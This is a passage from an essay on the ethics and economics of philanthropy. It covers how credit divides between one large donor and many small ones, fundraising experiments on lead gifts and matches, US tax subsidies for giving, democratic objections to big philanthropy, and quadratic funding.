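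Parfit's definition works badly for the vaccination project. The large donor alone could have stopped it, so the smallest group consists of that donor. By this definition, the small donors had no more to do with the project's success than Fred Astaire, Parfit's example of an irrelevant bystander. Yet at least 500 of them had to give for the project to succeed. Parfit did say that his definition needed something more for cases with no single smallest group, such as five people on a platform that needs four. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson denied that looking only at the effects of single acts was a mistake. Eggleston thought it was, but argued that Parfit's solution made merely taking part matter morally, which conflicted with his reasons for rejecting equal shares.

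Parfit came to agree with Jackson. In the draft paper *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. On this view, people should instead judge their own acts by the effects they have reason to expect, multiplying each possible effect by its probability. An act with a one-in-two chance of saving 20 lives and a one-in-five chance of losing five has an expected value of 10 − 1, or nine lives.

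Tiny probabilities can matter a great deal in such a calculation. In his book, Parfit takes the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election to be one in a hundred million. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is twice the average benefit to each American if that candidate wins, so voting is worthwhile if that average is more than half the burden of voting. He adds that nobody would want nuclear engineers to ignore one-in-a-million risks, since a reactor has many parts and runs for many days.

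The philosopher Shelly Kagan applies this reasoning to shopping in *Do I Make a Difference?* If a butcher orders chickens 25 at a time, most purchases have no effect on orders, but about one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. So on average, each chicken bought leads the butcher to order one more.

Suppose a small donor to the $9.5 million project is sure that the $9 million will arrive and thinks every number of other small donors from 0 to 999 is equally likely. The donor's $1,000 decides whether the project is funded only if exactly 499 others give, which has a one in 1,000 chance. Since 2,002 lives depend on the project, the expected effect of the gift is about two lives, about ten times what the donor would be credited with in proportion to dollars given.

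Mark Budolfson replies to this kind of argument that people often know they are nowhere near a threshold. In one of his examples, a man prints far more T-shirts each month than he ever sells, and would print more only if sales rose to a level far above any they have reached. Someone who buys one of the shirts can expect to have almost no effect on how many he prints, even though customers as a whole are the reason he prints any.

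The donor's uncertainty matters in the same way. If appeals like this one always bring in 900 to 1,100 small donors, the chance that only 499 others will give is almost zero, and so is the expected effect of one more gift. But if the project needs $10 million and every number from 900 to 1,100 is equally likely, the chance that the gift is decisive is one in 201, and a $1,000 gift can be expected to save about ten lives. Budolfson is right that the average effect of a gift can be a poor guide to its expected effect, which can be much smaller or much larger.

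This is less of a worry for donors than for shoppers, because an unsold chicken rots, while a charity that raises $500,000 too much can spend the extra on its next project. Each surplus dollar then does about as much good as an extra dollar for the charity's other work. The surplus does almost no good only if the charity has no other good use for the money. If the small gifts instead allow the large donor to give less, their effect depends on what the large donor does with the money saved.

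Charity evaluators can make a related mistake. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) sympathise with the aim of giving where money does the most good, but argue that evaluators assume benefits change smoothly as a charity gets more money, and that this is often false. An estimate of $5,000 per life saved would be accurate for the vaccination project as a whole, but a small donor couldn't use it to predict what their own $1,000 would do.

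### Luck and credit

The difference a gift makes may also affect how much credit its giver deserves. In the 1988 draft, Parfit describes the Causal View, on which blame depends partly on how much harm a person actually caused, and the Kantian View, on which it depends only on what the person intended and tried to do. On the Kantian View, a would-be murderer who misses is as guilty as one who succeeds. Parfit admits that our feelings often follow the Causal View. For example, someone running upstairs after leaving a baby in the bath may think they don't yet know how badly they have acted. But he thinks we should side with the Kantian View, because what people deserve can't depend on luck. He doubts that anyone deserves anything, since character is also a matter of luck.

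If credit works like blame, a small donor whose $1,000 makes a project succeed deserves no more credit than one whose $1,000 turns out to be surplus, because both gave the same sum for the same reason without knowing whether it would be needed. Likewise, the large donor deserves the same credit whether or not another billionaire was ready to pay. If one had been, the $9 million would have had no counterfactual impact, but the donor would have been trying to do the same thing at the same small personal cost.

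The Kantian View also rules out the common argument that large donors deserve more credit because so much depended on them. Much depends on the large donor because they have $9 million, and on most accounts a fortune owes a lot to luck.

### Benefits too small to notice

A small gift can seem pointless if nobody could notice its effect, even when it certainly has one. Parfit imagines a thousand wounded, thirsty men in a desert, and a thousand helpers who each have a pint of water. The helpers can pour their pints into a cart that will take the water to the men to share equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit supposes that once a hundred helpers have poured, none of the men could tell whether one more had. If unnoticeable benefits don't count, the other 900 helpers have no reason to add their water, and each man gets a tenth of a pint instead of a whole one.

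Nearly everyone will agree that the helpers should pour, but it is harder to say why. Parfit first appealed to what the helpers do together. In 1988 he preferred a simpler explanation, that each drop relieves a little pain even if nobody can notice it, and a thousand small reliefs add up. He concedes that this is more controversial than his point about small chances, because it is plausible to treat an unnoticeable benefit as no benefit, but not to treat a small chance as none. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts his conclusion that unnoticeable effects matter but calls his three main arguments for it "highly questionable". Kagan argues that some of the pints must make a noticeable difference, because all the pints together plainly change how the men feel, and they couldn't if no single pint ever did. Each helper therefore has a chance of pouring a pint that makes a noticeable difference.

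The same thing happens when a household gives $1,000 to a charity that serves a million people. Each person gets a tenth of a cent's worth of help, which nobody would notice, but 10,000 such households provide $10 worth per person. Whichever explanation is right, spreading a gift thinly is no reason to discount it.

A pint added to a full cart spills over the side and helps nobody. But if the cart is half full, Parfit thinks, a helper has the same reason to add a pint whether other people or the rain supplied the water already there. By this reasoning, the small donors to the vaccination project have the same reason to give whether the $9 million came from a billionaire, a government or a bequest.

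### How one gift changes other gifts

A large gift can persuade other people to give more, or convince them that their money isn't needed. Its counterfactual impact includes these effects. Charities use large gifts to attract smaller ones in two main ways. They can announce a lead gift, which they already have, or offer a match, which adds a fixed sum to every dollar that others give.

Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, tested matching gifts with an American civil-liberties group. In August 2005 the group wrote to 50,083 previous donors. Two-thirds of the letters, chosen at random, offered to match each dollar given with one, two or three dollars, and the rest didn't mention a match. The offer raised the share of people who gave from 1.8 to 2.2 per cent, and the amount given per letter, excluding the matching money, from $0.81 to $0.97, or 19 per cent. The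 two- and three-dollar matches did no better than the one-dollar match. Nearly all the effect came from states that had voted for George W. Bush, where giving rose by 55 per cent, so the result may depend on the group's politics.

Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, separated the effect of a match from the effect of knowing that a generous donor exists, which Karlan and List couldn't do. In June 2006 the Bavarian State Opera in Munich wrote to its audience asking for donations to a project that introduces disadvantaged children to opera. About 14,000 people received one of four letters at random. One letter didn't mention a large donor, and another said an anonymous donor had given €60,000. The other two said the same donor would match gifts, up to €60,000, by 50 or 100 per cent.

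| Letter | Share who gave | Average gift | Given per 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large donor mentioned | 3.7% | €74 | €2,750 |
| Lead gift of €60,000 | 3.5% | €132 | €4,620 |
| 50 per cent match | 4.2% | €101 | €4,240 |
| 100 per cent match | 4.2% | €92 | €3,880 |

The last column multiplies the two before it and leaves out the donor's own money. Announcing the gift didn't bring in more givers, but the average gift was much larger, and the total rose by about 68 per cent. A full match did worse than the announcement because people let the match replace part of what they would have given.

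Economists have two main explanations for why lead gifts work. A large gift may signal that the project is good, since a donor with a lot at stake has presumably checked. Or it may solve the problem facing the vaccination project's small donors, who don't want to pay for something that will fail unless others pay too. The opera's project was a series of small workshops that could use any sum, so the second explanation probably doesn't apply there.

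Later research has mostly confirmed that lead gifts work, but not that they always beat matches. *Comparing Charitable Fundraising Schemes* (Huck, Rasul and Shephard, 2015) used all 25,000 of the opera's letters to estimate responses to other offers, and still found that simply announcing the gift raised the most. But in *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, Epperson and Reif (2019) describe a later experiment in which a full match brought in 2.4 per cent more than an announced gift, and they consider the evidence mixed. Poor donors may also respond differently. In *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck reports that matching raised total giving by 37 per cent in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, because people with little money are much more sensitive to the price of giving.

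The widest recent evidence comes from *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025; revised July 2026), which combines 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. The price of giving is what a donor pays for each dollar the charity receives, so a dollar-for-dollar match halves it. Cutting the price by 1 per cent raised donors' own gifts by about 0.5 per cent, or 0.29 per cent after a correction for publication bias. A full match should therefore raise donors' own gifts by 14 to 25 per cent, which fits Karlan and List's 19 per cent. But the experiments vary so much that a new one could easily find that a match makes people give less. More than half used money that the researchers had handed out, and the estimates mix matches with rebates such as tax relief, although donors' own giving didn't differ significantly between the two.

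### When a large gift puts others off

If donors care only about how much money a project receives, each new gift gives everyone else a reason to give less. Economists call this crowding out. If it were complete, a lead gift of $9 million would add nothing, because other donors would cut their gifts by a total of $9 million.

Little of the evidence suggests that a large funder drives other donors away on a large scale. Faunalytics' *Increasing Charitable Donations*, a summary of research on fundraising, found only weak evidence that people give less to causes with more government support. Of the charities that received MacKenzie Scott's gifts, far more found fundraising easier afterwards than harder. However, some donors to GiveWell's recommendations held back after Coefficient Giving announced its $500 million plan.

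Crowding out may be more likely when a project has a fixed target, as the vaccination project does, because each dollar from one donor reduces what the others need to give. Epperson and Reif describe an appeal for an environmental education programme with a target of $5,000, in which people gave about 10 per cent less when their gifts were matched. Nobody tested whether this difference could be due to chance, but a laboratory game with a similar target showed crowding out.

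A gift can also change when people give rather than how much. In an experiment Karlan and List mention, students in Zurich who were offered a match later gave less than those who weren't. If a match only brings next year's gifts forward, the donor who paid for it has added much less than the first year's results suggest.

### Taking credit for other people's money

A match raises only the money that people would not have given without it, though donors who offer one sometimes talk as if they had raised every dollar that came in. In Karlan and List's experiment, people offered the match gave $32,294. They would have given about $27,100 without it, so the offer raised only about $5,100. At the promised rates, the matches cost the anonymous donors about $64,600, so each dollar of match money drew about 8 cents from other people. The pooled estimates imply between 12 and 20 cents for a dollar-for-dollar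 match, which is still far from doubling anyone's impact.

A lead gift can do better if the charity tells more people about it, which costs almost nothing. The opera announced the €60,000 in about 3,500 letters, which brought in about €6,500 more than the same number of ordinary letters would have, or 11 cents per euro of the lead gift. If the opera had sent that letter to all 25,000 people and they had responded similarly, the increase would have been about €47,000, or 78 cents per euro.

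Small donors can overstate their impact too. Someone who gives $50 to a charity that promises a dollar-for-dollar match may think they have raised $100. They are right if the large donor funding the match would otherwise have kept the other $50. But if the small donor gave only because of the match, the large donor can claim the same $100. Under the Shapley value, each gets credit for half, because both were essential. If the large donor would have given the money anyway, the small donor added only $50, and the promise of a match was misleading.

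Suppose the large donor to the vaccination project announced the $9 million first, and the 1,000 small donors responded as generously as the opera's audience. Without the announcement, they would have given only about $595,000, so the large donor is responsible for about $405,000 of their $1 million as well as the $9 million. That raises the large donor's share of the money from 90 per cent to about 94 per cent.

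Even that may be too high if the $405,000 would otherwise have gone to other charities. If those charities do as much good per dollar, the announcement only moved the money around. Epperson and Reif say researchers should pay more attention to competition between charities, and none of the experiments on matches or lead gifts described here measured what people gave elsewhere. If the $405,000 came from the small donors' own spending, it did add to total giving, but the small donors paid for it, not the person who persuaded them. On average, each gave $405 more than they otherwise would have.

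## Control over giving and the value of many donors

When 10,000 households give $1,000 each, 10,000 households decide where the money goes. When the large donor gives $10 million, one person decides. Some political theorists think this counts against the large gift even if the money buys exactly the same things. Their argument usually has three premises:

1. Large gifts shape matters that citizens ought to decide together, such as how to run public schools.
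2. The public pays for part of each gift through tax relief.
3. Donors don't have to answer to the public for what they do.

The second and third premises are also true of ordinary donors. Nobody can vote out a household that gives $1,000 to a bad charity, and since 2026 almost any American taxpayer can deduct such a gift. The case against the large donor in particular therefore depends on the size of the gift, because $10 million can change what a school district does in a way that no single $1,000 gift can.

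### Three versions of the objection

In Pocket's *Against Big Philanthropy*, the political philosopher Rob Reich calls big philanthropy a "plutocratic voice in our democracy". He complains that it is unaccountable, opaque, perpetual, subsidized, and directed by the donor. Democracies promise citizens an equal say in public decisions, but a billionaire's foundation gives one citizen a much larger say than the rest.

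The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings is more concerned with how gifts change relationships between people. In a 2022 interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she described two harms that giving can do even when it makes people better off. It can take control of shared matters away from citizens, and it can be paternalistic, requiring recipients to defer to the donor's ideas about what is good for them. Her main example of lost control is the Gates Foundation's offer to help states apply for federal education grants if they could show that their plans matched the foundation's priorities. Nobody involved was corrupt, but the states set their education policy partly to please a donor.

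Ted Lechterman, another political philosopher, argues for a principle of "democratic sovereignty," under which citizens should collectively authorize the major decisions about their society. On this view, private donors shouldn't settle matters of basic justice, such as whether every child gets a decent education, however well they would do it. Lechterman has no such objection to private money for an art museum, since justice doesn't require one.

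These three arguments have little force against the gift in the running example, because the recipients of a cash transfer can spend it as they like, and an extra $1,000 for a poor family doesn't settle any public question. All three would apply if the large donor paid for a new school curriculum instead.

### How the public pays up to 73 cents

Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) estimate that the public covers up to 73 cents of every dollar that a very rich American gives. Their report, *Gilded Giving 2026*, was published by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research center in Washington. The law professors Roger Colinvaux and Ray Madoff calculated an earlier figure of 74 cents, and *Two Bold Proposals to Tax Wealth Across the Land*, on the Institute's website, shows their steps. The same steps give 73 cents under the 2026 rules.

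Suppose a donor gives away shares worth $1 million that cost almost nothing to buy.

1. The donor deducts the $1 million from taxable income. The top rate of income tax is 37 per cent, but since 2026 the deduction has been worth at most 35 per cent, so it saves $350,000.
2. If the donor had sold the shares, the profit would have been subject to capital gains tax at 20 per cent. Giving them away avoids this tax and saves another $200,000.
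3. The gift has now cost the donor $450,000, which would otherwise have gone to the donor's heirs after estate tax at 40 per cent. That saves a further $180,000.

The three savings total $730,000, so the heirs end up only $270,000 poorer. This assumes the donor would otherwise have sold the shares and left the proceeds to the heirs. Other assumptions give smaller totals, shown here in cents per dollar given.

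| What would have happened to the dollar otherwise | Income tax saved | Capital gains tax saved | Estate tax saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sold, proceeds left to heirs | 35 | 20 | 18 | 73 |
| Shares kept until death | 35 | 0 | 26 | 61 |
| Shares sold, proceeds spent | 35 | 20 | 0 | 55 |
| Cash spent | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

The second row may be the most realistic for a billionaire, because American law cancels the capital gains tax on shares that the owner keeps until death. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026) uses a top capital gains rate of 23.8 per cent, which would raise the first row from 73 cents to about 75, and state taxes could add more.

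Someone who gives away a large part of a fortune in one year gets less income tax relief. Donors can deduct gifts of shares only up to 30 per cent of their income for the year, or 20 per cent for gifts to most private foundations, and they can carry the excess forward for no more than five years. A billionaire whose wealth is mostly unsold shares may have little income to deduct the gift from.

### How the 2026 rules treat the two sides

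American taxpayers can either itemize, which means listing their deductions one by one, or take a standard deduction, which in 2026 is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple. Until 2026, only itemizers could normally deduct charitable gifts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026), 83 per cent of taxpayers with incomes of $5 million or more itemized in 2023, compared with 9 per cent of those with incomes between $50,000 and $100,000.

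The law that Congress passed in 2025 capped the value of the deduction at 35 per cent, which costs a couple with $1 million of taxable income and $100,000 of deductions an extra $2,000 in tax. It also stopped itemizers from deducting the part of their gifts that falls below 0.5 per cent of their income, and it let people who don't itemize deduct up to $1,000 of gifts, or $2,000 for a couple.

All three changes narrow the gap between rich and ordinary donors, but it is still wide. A household on $60,000 pays 12 per cent on its last dollars of income, so a $1,000 gift saves it $120. All 10,000 households together save $1.2 million. The large donor can save up to $7.3 million by giving the same $10 million total. If the fortune's $500 million a year all counts as taxable income, the first $2.5 million of the gift earns no income tax relief, and the maximum saving falls to about $6.8 million.

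The earlier estimate that the large donor's gift does about 2.5 per cent more net good assumed that givers bear the whole cost themselves. Suppose instead that households on $60,000 have to make up the lost tax. Under log utility, the $7.3 million costs those households about 122 units of welfare. The 10,000 ordinary donors and the taxpayers who subsidize them still lose about 168 units between them. The large donor's advantage shrinks to 0.7 per cent because taxpayers funded much of the gift. If richer taxpayers made up the lost tax, the advantage would shrink less.

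In 2026, the top 1 per cent of taxpayers will receive 63.5 per cent of the benefit of the tax relief for giving, and the top 0.1 per cent will receive 39.4 per cent, according to estimates that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Service expects the new deduction to have a minimal effect on giving, since it mostly rewards people for gifts they would have made anyway, and someone already at the limit saves no more tax by giving another dollar. Bergdoll and Rooney, in *Tax changes taking effect in 2026 may boost the number of donors*, are more hopeful about participation, predicting more donors but about $5.7 billion a year less in total giving.

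### What would happen without the subsidy

In *Highlights From The Comments On Billionaire Philanthropy*, a post on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends billionaire philanthropy against the complaint about tax relief. He imagines a foundation that saves ten million lives. If ending the deduction cut its money by 37 per cent, the top rate of relief at the time, it would save only 6.3 million, and 3.7 million more people would die. Alexander doesn't think it matters much that other billionaires waste their money on polo clubs, because giving "isn't being graded on a curve". He argues that a few enormous successes can justify many failures, as they do for an investor who backs a hundred start-ups and finds one Facebook.

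The 37 per cent figure depends on Alexander's assumption that donors would keep spending as much of their own money as before, which amounts to a price elasticity of giving of −1. The Congressional Research Service reviewed the evidence and settled on about −0.5, with individual studies ranging from almost 0 to −1.2. At −0.5, the foundation would lose about 21 per cent of its money and save about 2.1 million fewer lives, rather than 3.7 million fewer. Large tax cuts in 1981 and 1986 made giving much more expensive for the richest Americans, yet giving as a share of the economy hardly changed, which also suggests that donors respond weakly to price.

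Ending the tax relief would also give the government more money to spend. Suppose the large donor gives $10 million in cash, with relief of 35 cents on the dollar. Without the relief, and with an elasticity of −0.5, the donor would give about $8.1 million. The charity would lose about $1.9 million and the Treasury would gain $3.5 million. Ending the relief would do more good only if each extra dollar of government spending did more than about 55 per cent as much good as a dollar given to the charity.

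Government spending passes that test easily if the charity is an opera house or a polo club. It would almost certainly fail if the charity buys mosquito nets, unless Congress spent the money on something comparable. So it makes little sense to defend or condemn the subsidy for all large gifts at once. Alexander agrees, and would rather exclude bad uses from tax relief, for instance with stricter rules on political spending, than weaken every billionaire's foundation. But somebody would have to decide which causes are good enough, and donors would lobby over the list. Saunders-Hastings proposes giving the deduction only for gifts without conditions, which wouldn't require anyone to rank causes. That rule would cover MacKenzie Scott's gifts but not the kind of grant that changes a state's education policy.

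Libertarians reject the premise that untaxed money belongs to the public, but they can't easily defend tax relief for donations either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) points out, subsidizing gifts interferes with some people's liberty for the benefit of others, so a consistent libertarian should want the state to neither interfere with donors nor subsidize them.

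### Whom donors answer to

Voters can remove a politician who runs the schools badly, but a donor who does the same risks only money and reputation. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich, objects that this view of accountability is too formal. Public opinion influences federal judges even though they don't face elections. It presumably has some influence on foundations too, since they care about their reputations and need other people's cooperation.

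Informal pressure doesn't seem to have made large foundations spend quickly, though. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year. Collins and colleagues found that the 144 foundations with more than $1 billion had a median payout of 5.1 per cent in 2024. Foundations in general earned an average of 7.2 per cent a year on their investments over five years. A foundation with those returns and that payout grows by about 2 per cent a year and can last forever. The Lilly Endowment, now the largest, paid out only 3 per cent in 2024 and did not reach 5 per cent again until 2025.

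Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout. A donor puts money into an account at a sponsoring charity, often one that an investment firm set up, takes the tax relief immediately, and recommends grants whenever they like. At four of the largest sponsors, the accounts held $6.84 for every dollar they paid out. Collins, Flannery and DeVaan estimate in *The True Cost of Billionaire Philanthropy*, an earlier report for the same Institute, that about 41 cents of every dollar individuals gave in 2022 went to a foundation or a donor-advised fund.

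Slow spending can be useful, as it was when the Rockefeller Foundation paid for 22 years of plant breeding. But taxpayers give up revenue now for benefits that may come decades later, and they have no say in the timing. This problem doesn't arise when a household gives $1,000 directly to a charity.

### Good results and bad procedure

Some objections to large donors would disappear if their projects worked. Critics often say, for example, that rich people with grand ambitions know little about schools. Lechterman describes a group of foundations that in the late 1990s settled on a programme of competition, school choice and performance measurement for American schools. They paid for advocacy groups, supported sympathetic candidates and offered money to underfunded public agencies. He writes in The Conversation that most Americans were satisfied with their schools, and that after decades of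 these reforms the country still ranked below most comparable ones. An official at the Gates Foundation told a researcher, "We have this enormous power to sway the public conversations."

Better test scores would answer the complaint about ignorance, but not Lechterman's other complaint, that the foundations wronged their fellow citizens by bypassing public debate, whatever the results. Saunders-Hastings takes a similar view. Evidence about whether a large gift does good therefore can't settle whether the donor had any right to make the decision.

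The argument over Newark shows how hard the second question can be to answer. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, gave $100 million to reform the city's schools. Some of Alexander's readers thought this subverted local democracy, because control of the schools belonged to the people of Newark. Alexander replied that, as he understood it, Zuckerberg had imposed no conditions. The elected mayor, Cory Booker, already wanted the reforms, and the gift came to only about 4 per cent of the school budget. Alexander also argued that a government can refuse a billionaire's help if it doesn't want it.

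This is a good reply to the charge that Zuckerberg seized control, but it doesn't fully answer Saunders-Hastings. A city that is short of money can't refuse $100 million as freely as a rich one, and 4 per cent of a budget may affect how officials spend the other 96 per cent. A donor can also have a lot of influence without setting conditions, by choosing which mayor's plan to fund. Voters in Newark could remove Booker, but they had no control over which city received the money.

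How much the loss of democratic control matters compared with lives saved is a moral judgment. Saunders-Hastings doesn't claim that it usually outweighs the benefits, and that would be hard to believe when a gift saves millions of lives. The objection is more serious when the benefit is small or disputed and the donor is changing an institution that belongs to other people. It hardly applies to giving people cash or bed nets they want. But Saunders-Hastings warns that foreign donors can weaken democracy in poor countries if citizens come to look to them, rather than their own government, for basic services. Ten thousand foreign households giving through one charity could have the same effect as one foreign billionaire.

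### When voters won't act

Voters sometimes neglect people whom a large donor can help. Julius Rosenwald, who made a fortune in retailing, worked with the educator Booker T. Washington and helped pay for about 5,000 schoolhouses for Black children in the American South in the 1910s and 1920s. Historians credit the schools with large gains in education. It would be unreasonable to object that Rosenwald bypassed the democratic process, because white politicians had no intention of spending fairly on those children and most of their parents couldn't vote.

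Lechterman offers Rosenwald as a model partly because he limited his own power. Local communities had to contribute money and agree to take the schools into the public system, and Rosenwald made his heirs spend all of his foundation's fund after his death in 1932. Rosenwald supplied money that the communities didn't have, and the many small contributions showed that local people wanted the schools.

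Reich himself defends foundations because they can take risks that governments and companies avoid. Politicians need results before the next election and companies need profits, but a foundation can spend twenty years testing an idea and then let voters decide whether to adopt it. Large donors can also pay for groups that speak for people with little political power. *Policy Plutocrats* (2016), an article on almost 200 leading American philanthropists, found that more than half had serious ambitions to change public policy, but that they also funded organisations for marginalised groups. According to Boesch's review of her book, Saunders-Hastings accepts some undemocratic giving as a "countervailing force" against worse influences.

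In a review of Lechterman's book, Saunders-Hastings asks how much democratic control a donor can take away when public institutions already ignore most citizens. Lechterman replies that donors who take over a government's work also take over its duty to give people a say, and should regard the arrangement as temporary. That seems right for a school system. What this duty requires of an American who buys bed nets for children in another country is less clear, since American voters never represented those children.

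### What many donors add

A charity with 10,000 donors may, for example, have evidence of public support that a charity with one donor lacks, even if both receive $10 million. If thousands of people each give up $1,000 for a cause, a legislator can reasonably conclude that many voters care about it, whereas one billionaire's gift shows only what one person wants.

But this evidence gives more weight to people with money to spare, and it is a weak guide to whether a charity works, since donors seldom compare results. It also reflects what givers want, which may not be what recipients want. Saunders-Hastings makes this point about crowdfunding. When the people who pay for a project are also the people it affects, small gifts are a little like votes. Otherwise, thousands of donors can impose their preferences on others just as one rich donor can, though they find it harder to attach and enforce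 conditions.

Giving may also be a useful civic habit. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein argues that small-dollar donating is a democratic practice, and Reich thinks that support from a broad base of citizens helps keep civil society diverse, so that the government doesn't define the public good alone. If so, the fall in the number of American donors is a loss even in years when total giving rises. Nobody has put a reliable figure on this loss, but in the running example a small civic benefit would offset the large donor's advantage. The ordinary households' extra loss of welfare is equivalent to about $10 million for people on their incomes. A civic benefit worth about 8 cents to each of the roughly 130 million American households would cancel it.

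Having many donors can also protect a charity. Small donors tend to provide steadier income, and a charity with several sources of money can refuse a donor who wants to change its mission. Some republican philosophers, who think of freedom as not being at anyone's mercy, similarly argue that recipients are less dependent when enough philanthropists compete to help them. Having many donors may also protect charities from governments. Collins and colleagues describe large American funders that have stayed silent or changed their work to avoid trouble with the Trump administration. A government can threaten 144 big foundations much more easily than millions of households, most of which have little to fear from an investigation into a $50 gift.

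Donors are still richer than non-donors, so several theorists want to spread the power to give more evenly. Ryan Pevnick suggests replacing tax relief with vouchers of equal value, which every citizen could give to a charity. Lechterman would go further for charities that promote ideas, allowing them to accept only vouchers. People could buy extra vouchers, but each would cost more than the last, making it very expensive for a rich person to dominate.

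### Quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a formula that counts the number of donors as well as the dollars. Under quadratic funding, people give what they like, and a central fund tops up each project until it has

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's contribution. A single gift of $100 produces (√100)², which is $100, so the fund adds nothing. A hundred gifts of $1 produce (100 × √1)², which is $10,000, so the fund adds $9,900.

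The match can be divided up by pairs of donors. Multiplying out the squared sum of square roots gives everyone's own contributions, plus a match of 2√(a × b) for each pair of people who give a and b. A single donor forms no pairs and so gets no match. If 100 people give $1 each, they form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2, for a match of $9,900.

The formula is meant to solve a familiar problem with public goods. Suppose an extra dollar spent on a park is worth 5 cents to each of 100 neighbors. Together they gain $5, but none of them will pay a dollar to get 5 cents. Let S be the sum of all the square roots. When a person who has given c adds one more dollar, the formula raises the project's funding by S / √c dollars. If each extra dollar of funding is worth v to that person, they will keep giving until

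v × S / √c = 1, which means v = √c / S

The values of v for all the contributors add up to S / S, or 1. So giving stops when one more dollar for the project is worth exactly one dollar to the contributors combined, which is where an economist would want it to stop.

In the running example, the formula would turn the large donor's $10 million into $10 million, and the same sum from 10,000 households into $100 billion. No fund could pay that, so in practice a fund has a fixed pool and shares it in proportion to what the formula calls for. With a pool of $1,020, three projects that each raised $100 would fare like this:

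| Gifts | Full match under the formula | Share of the $1,020 pool |
|---|---|---|
| One of $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Four of $25 | $300 | $30 |
| One hundred of $1 | $9,900 | $990 |

If the pool is too small for the full match, the proof no longer strictly holds, because an extra dollar from a donor brings in less than the formula specifies. The proof also makes the demanding assumptions that people know what a project is worth to them and what others will give, and that they decide independently. It ignores diminishing marginal utility and counts a dollar's worth of benefit equally whoever receives it, so rich donors keep some advantage. Under the formula, a $9 million gift has about 95 times the influence of one household's $1,000 gift, though it is 9,000 times as large.

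The proof also assumes that people give for their own benefit, so it suits a park or a piece of free software better than aid to strangers. But poor recipients could have real influence if they gave small amounts themselves. Under the formula, ten thousand people giving $1 each would call for $100 million, ten times the large donor's $10 million.

The formula is easy to abuse because it favors projects with many donors. Someone who opens 100 fake accounts and sends $1 from each to their own project turns $100 into $10,000. Real people can also collude. If ten friends each give $1,000 to a project that one of them controls, the project is due $100,000 under the formula, and they can split the $90,000 profit. If the pool is fixed, cheating also takes money from honest projects. A rich donor could also get around the formula by giving $1,000 to each of 10,000 people on condition that they donate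 it to a particular project.

Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, has used quadratic funding since 2019 and has distributed tens of millions of dollars. Fake accounts and coordinated giving have been persistent problems. Gitcoin has responded by asking donors for evidence that they are real people and by reducing the match for pairs of donors who keep supporting the same projects. However, identity checks put off some honest donors, and the reduced match also affects members of close communities, who often support the same projects for good reasons.

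The rounds have shown that many small donors can direct a large sum but sometimes reward popularity. In one round in early 2020, a Twitter account that promoted Ethereum did very well in the media category. It is hard to say whether that was a mistake, because there is no independent measure of what most of these projects are worth.

Quadratic funding also doesn't remove large donors. Most of Gitcoin's matching money has come from rich backers, such as the Ethereum Foundation. A billionaire who put $10 million into a matching pool would let thousands of other people choose among the projects, but would probably still decide which kinds of project could apply.
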